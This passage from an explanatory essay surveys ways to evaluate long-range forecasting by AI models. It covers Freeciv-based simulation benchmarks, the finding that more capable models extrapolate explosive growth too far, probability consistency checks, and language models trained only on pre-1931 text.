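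The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show the same difficulty. The nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear use. Giving the specialists more weight for their better score would not have changed the longest-range labels much, since both groups put the chance over a century at about 40%. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether their best forecasters were suited to a quiet period and would be the most vulnerable to a sudden shock.

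Forecasters with strong short-range records also disagree about the distant future. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects AI to transform the world more than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected. In that tournament, participants' accuracy on the first resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100.

### Worlds that researchers can replay

Even at short horizons, a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model will do well on conditional ones, such as "What would happen if we did this?" According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did worse on conditional questions and seemed to misunderstand them. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

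The Institute's test based on the strategy game Freeciv can supply the missing outcomes. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop computer-played games at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on each civilization's cities, money, technology and wars. The forecaster answers questions about seven dates, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. A typical question is whether a civilization called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues, which reveals the answers.

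The models did very poorly on the distant questions. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the two longer horizons. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so poor comprehension does not explain these scores. Ten people who tried 24 of the questions about quantities did no better as a group than if they had treated every range of answers as equally likely.

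Lee, Merrill and Karger also compared 30 models' rankings in the game with their rankings on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose to 0.48 at 210. Models' real-world rankings therefore best predicted their rankings on the game's short-range forecasts.

To test conditional forecasts, Lee, Merrill and Karger altered saved games, turning a civilization into a republic in one pilot and giving it 500 gold in another. All nine models made better forecasts for the changed game when told about the change. But Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on the republic questions than on the originals, scoring 0.360 compared with 0.169 (lower is better). It scored 0.165 when the added condition changed nothing, so the conditional wording did not cause the worse score. The model seems to have used the information but misjudged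 much of its effect.

So far, each question resolves from a single continuation of the game. The researchers propose replaying the same position many times with different random numbers and using the share of games in which the event happened as the label. These labels would be similar to the win rates that Singh and colleagues used for football, and much less noisy than single outcomes.

### When better models make worse long-range forecasts

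In *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), the same team used the game to test whether the best short-range models are also the best long-range ones. They asked models for a range of possible values for quantities such as the size of a treasury, and scored the whole range. More capable models tended to be more accurate at 30 turns (a correlation of 0.67) but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42). Choosing a model by its short-range score would therefore have tended to pick a worse one for the distant questions.

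The more capable models were better at spotting growth and projected it further, so their estimates of how high a quantity might go were far too high when a war or a collapse ended the growth. Merrill and colleagues reproduced the effect with simulated epidemics. The correlation was −0.62 when the numbers grew exponentially and then declined, and +0.61 when they grew linearly before a similar drop.

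Real data showed the same reversal. In 1,339 records of measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, then extrapolated the trend to a figure about seven million times too high.

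None of this was visible on yes-or-no questions. In the game, more capable models still had better Brier scores on them, because a Brier score doesn't depend on how far an estimate misses the threshold. Influenza data showed no reversal, so the effect requires explosive growth that may suddenly stop. The models are also older than the leading systems of late 2026. Still, the results show that short-range success can encourage expecting too much change, the opposite of Sempere's mistake.

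How far these results apply outside the game is uncertain. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players don't adapt as people would. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which describes another Freeciv test, warns that its scores don't validate policy advice for human societies. Astral Codex Ten more modestly suggests that the gap between ordinary and conditional accuracy may be similar in the game and the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast. This also assumes that a result transfers from the game, but researchers can test it on real conditional questions whose conditions come true.

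### Checking forecasts against one another

An evaluator can also look for contradictions between a model's forecasts, which requires no outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) check forecasts against ten rules of probability. One rule is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Another is that the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of both. This second rule provides a partial check on conditional questions that may never resolve.

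The simplest rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a ceasefire will break by a deadline and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it will hold. A trader who sells one share in each answer at those prices collects $1.10 and will owe exactly $1, whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues measure the contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices move with each bet. For forecasts *f* and *g*, it is

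−2 ln[√(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*)].

Here the measure equals −2 ln(0.447 + 0.548), or 0.01, which is the threshold for failing the test. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they score 0.057 because the same gap produces a higher score when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

The correlation between a model's consistency and its accuracy was above 0.9 for some rules, including those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. These figures come from questions that resolved within a few months in 2024. Paleka and colleagues' long-range benchmark uses consistency to judge forecasts for 2028, which again assumes that the relationship holds over longer periods. When the researchers adjusted a model's answers to satisfy some of the rules, the answers became neither more consistent with the other rules nor more accurate.

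Training on outcomes produced a similarly uneven result. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on the 2028 questions before and after training on OpenForesight. In their detailed results, the average guaranteed profit fell by 15% and a second measure of inconsistency fell by 4%. The main text gives 44% and 19%, but the scores for the individual rules support the smaller figures. The model got worse on the rule about opposites, where its score rose from 0.043 to 0.063. A model that gave 62% to both an event and its opposite would score about 0.06.

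Language models can also be inconsistent for trivial reasons. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against models' forecasts of stock returns. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase that profit tenfold.

A forecaster can pass every consistency test and still be very inaccurate. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result it later achieved would have been consistent if they also gave a 97.7% chance against it. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) points out that a contradiction doesn't prove that forecasts are inaccurate either. If the true chance of an event is 50%, answers of 50% for the event and 60% for its opposite are inconsistent, but they are much closer to the truth than consistent answers of 10% and 90%.

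Consistency tests also miss the error most specific to long horizons, which is failing to raise the probability enough for a later deadline. A war by 2050 must be at least as likely as a war by 2030, so a model that gives 10% for 2030 and 5% for 2050 fails the test. But a model that gives 10% for both passes, even if the risk continues unchanged for the extra 20 years.

### Models that have read only old books

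Researchers could immediately score long-range forecasts from a model with no knowledge of recent decades. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Its developers measured how improbable short descriptions of later events were according to the model. The descriptions became more improbable after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then the measure leveled off.

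This does not yet test forecasting, since such a model may assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite launch just because of its vocabulary, whatever the model would have predicted about space travel. A fairer test would compare real events with equally plausible ones that never happened. The developers plan further tests of how accuracy declines as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Old text can also contain later knowledge. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface from a 1960 edition. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events.

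These models are also weak by modern standards, partly because scanning errors damage so much of their training text. In the talkie team's experiments, models trained on standard scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Even a clear measurement of how these models' accuracy declines over several decades might not apply to stronger models, which made less accurate long-range forecasts than weaker models in Merrill and colleagues' tests.
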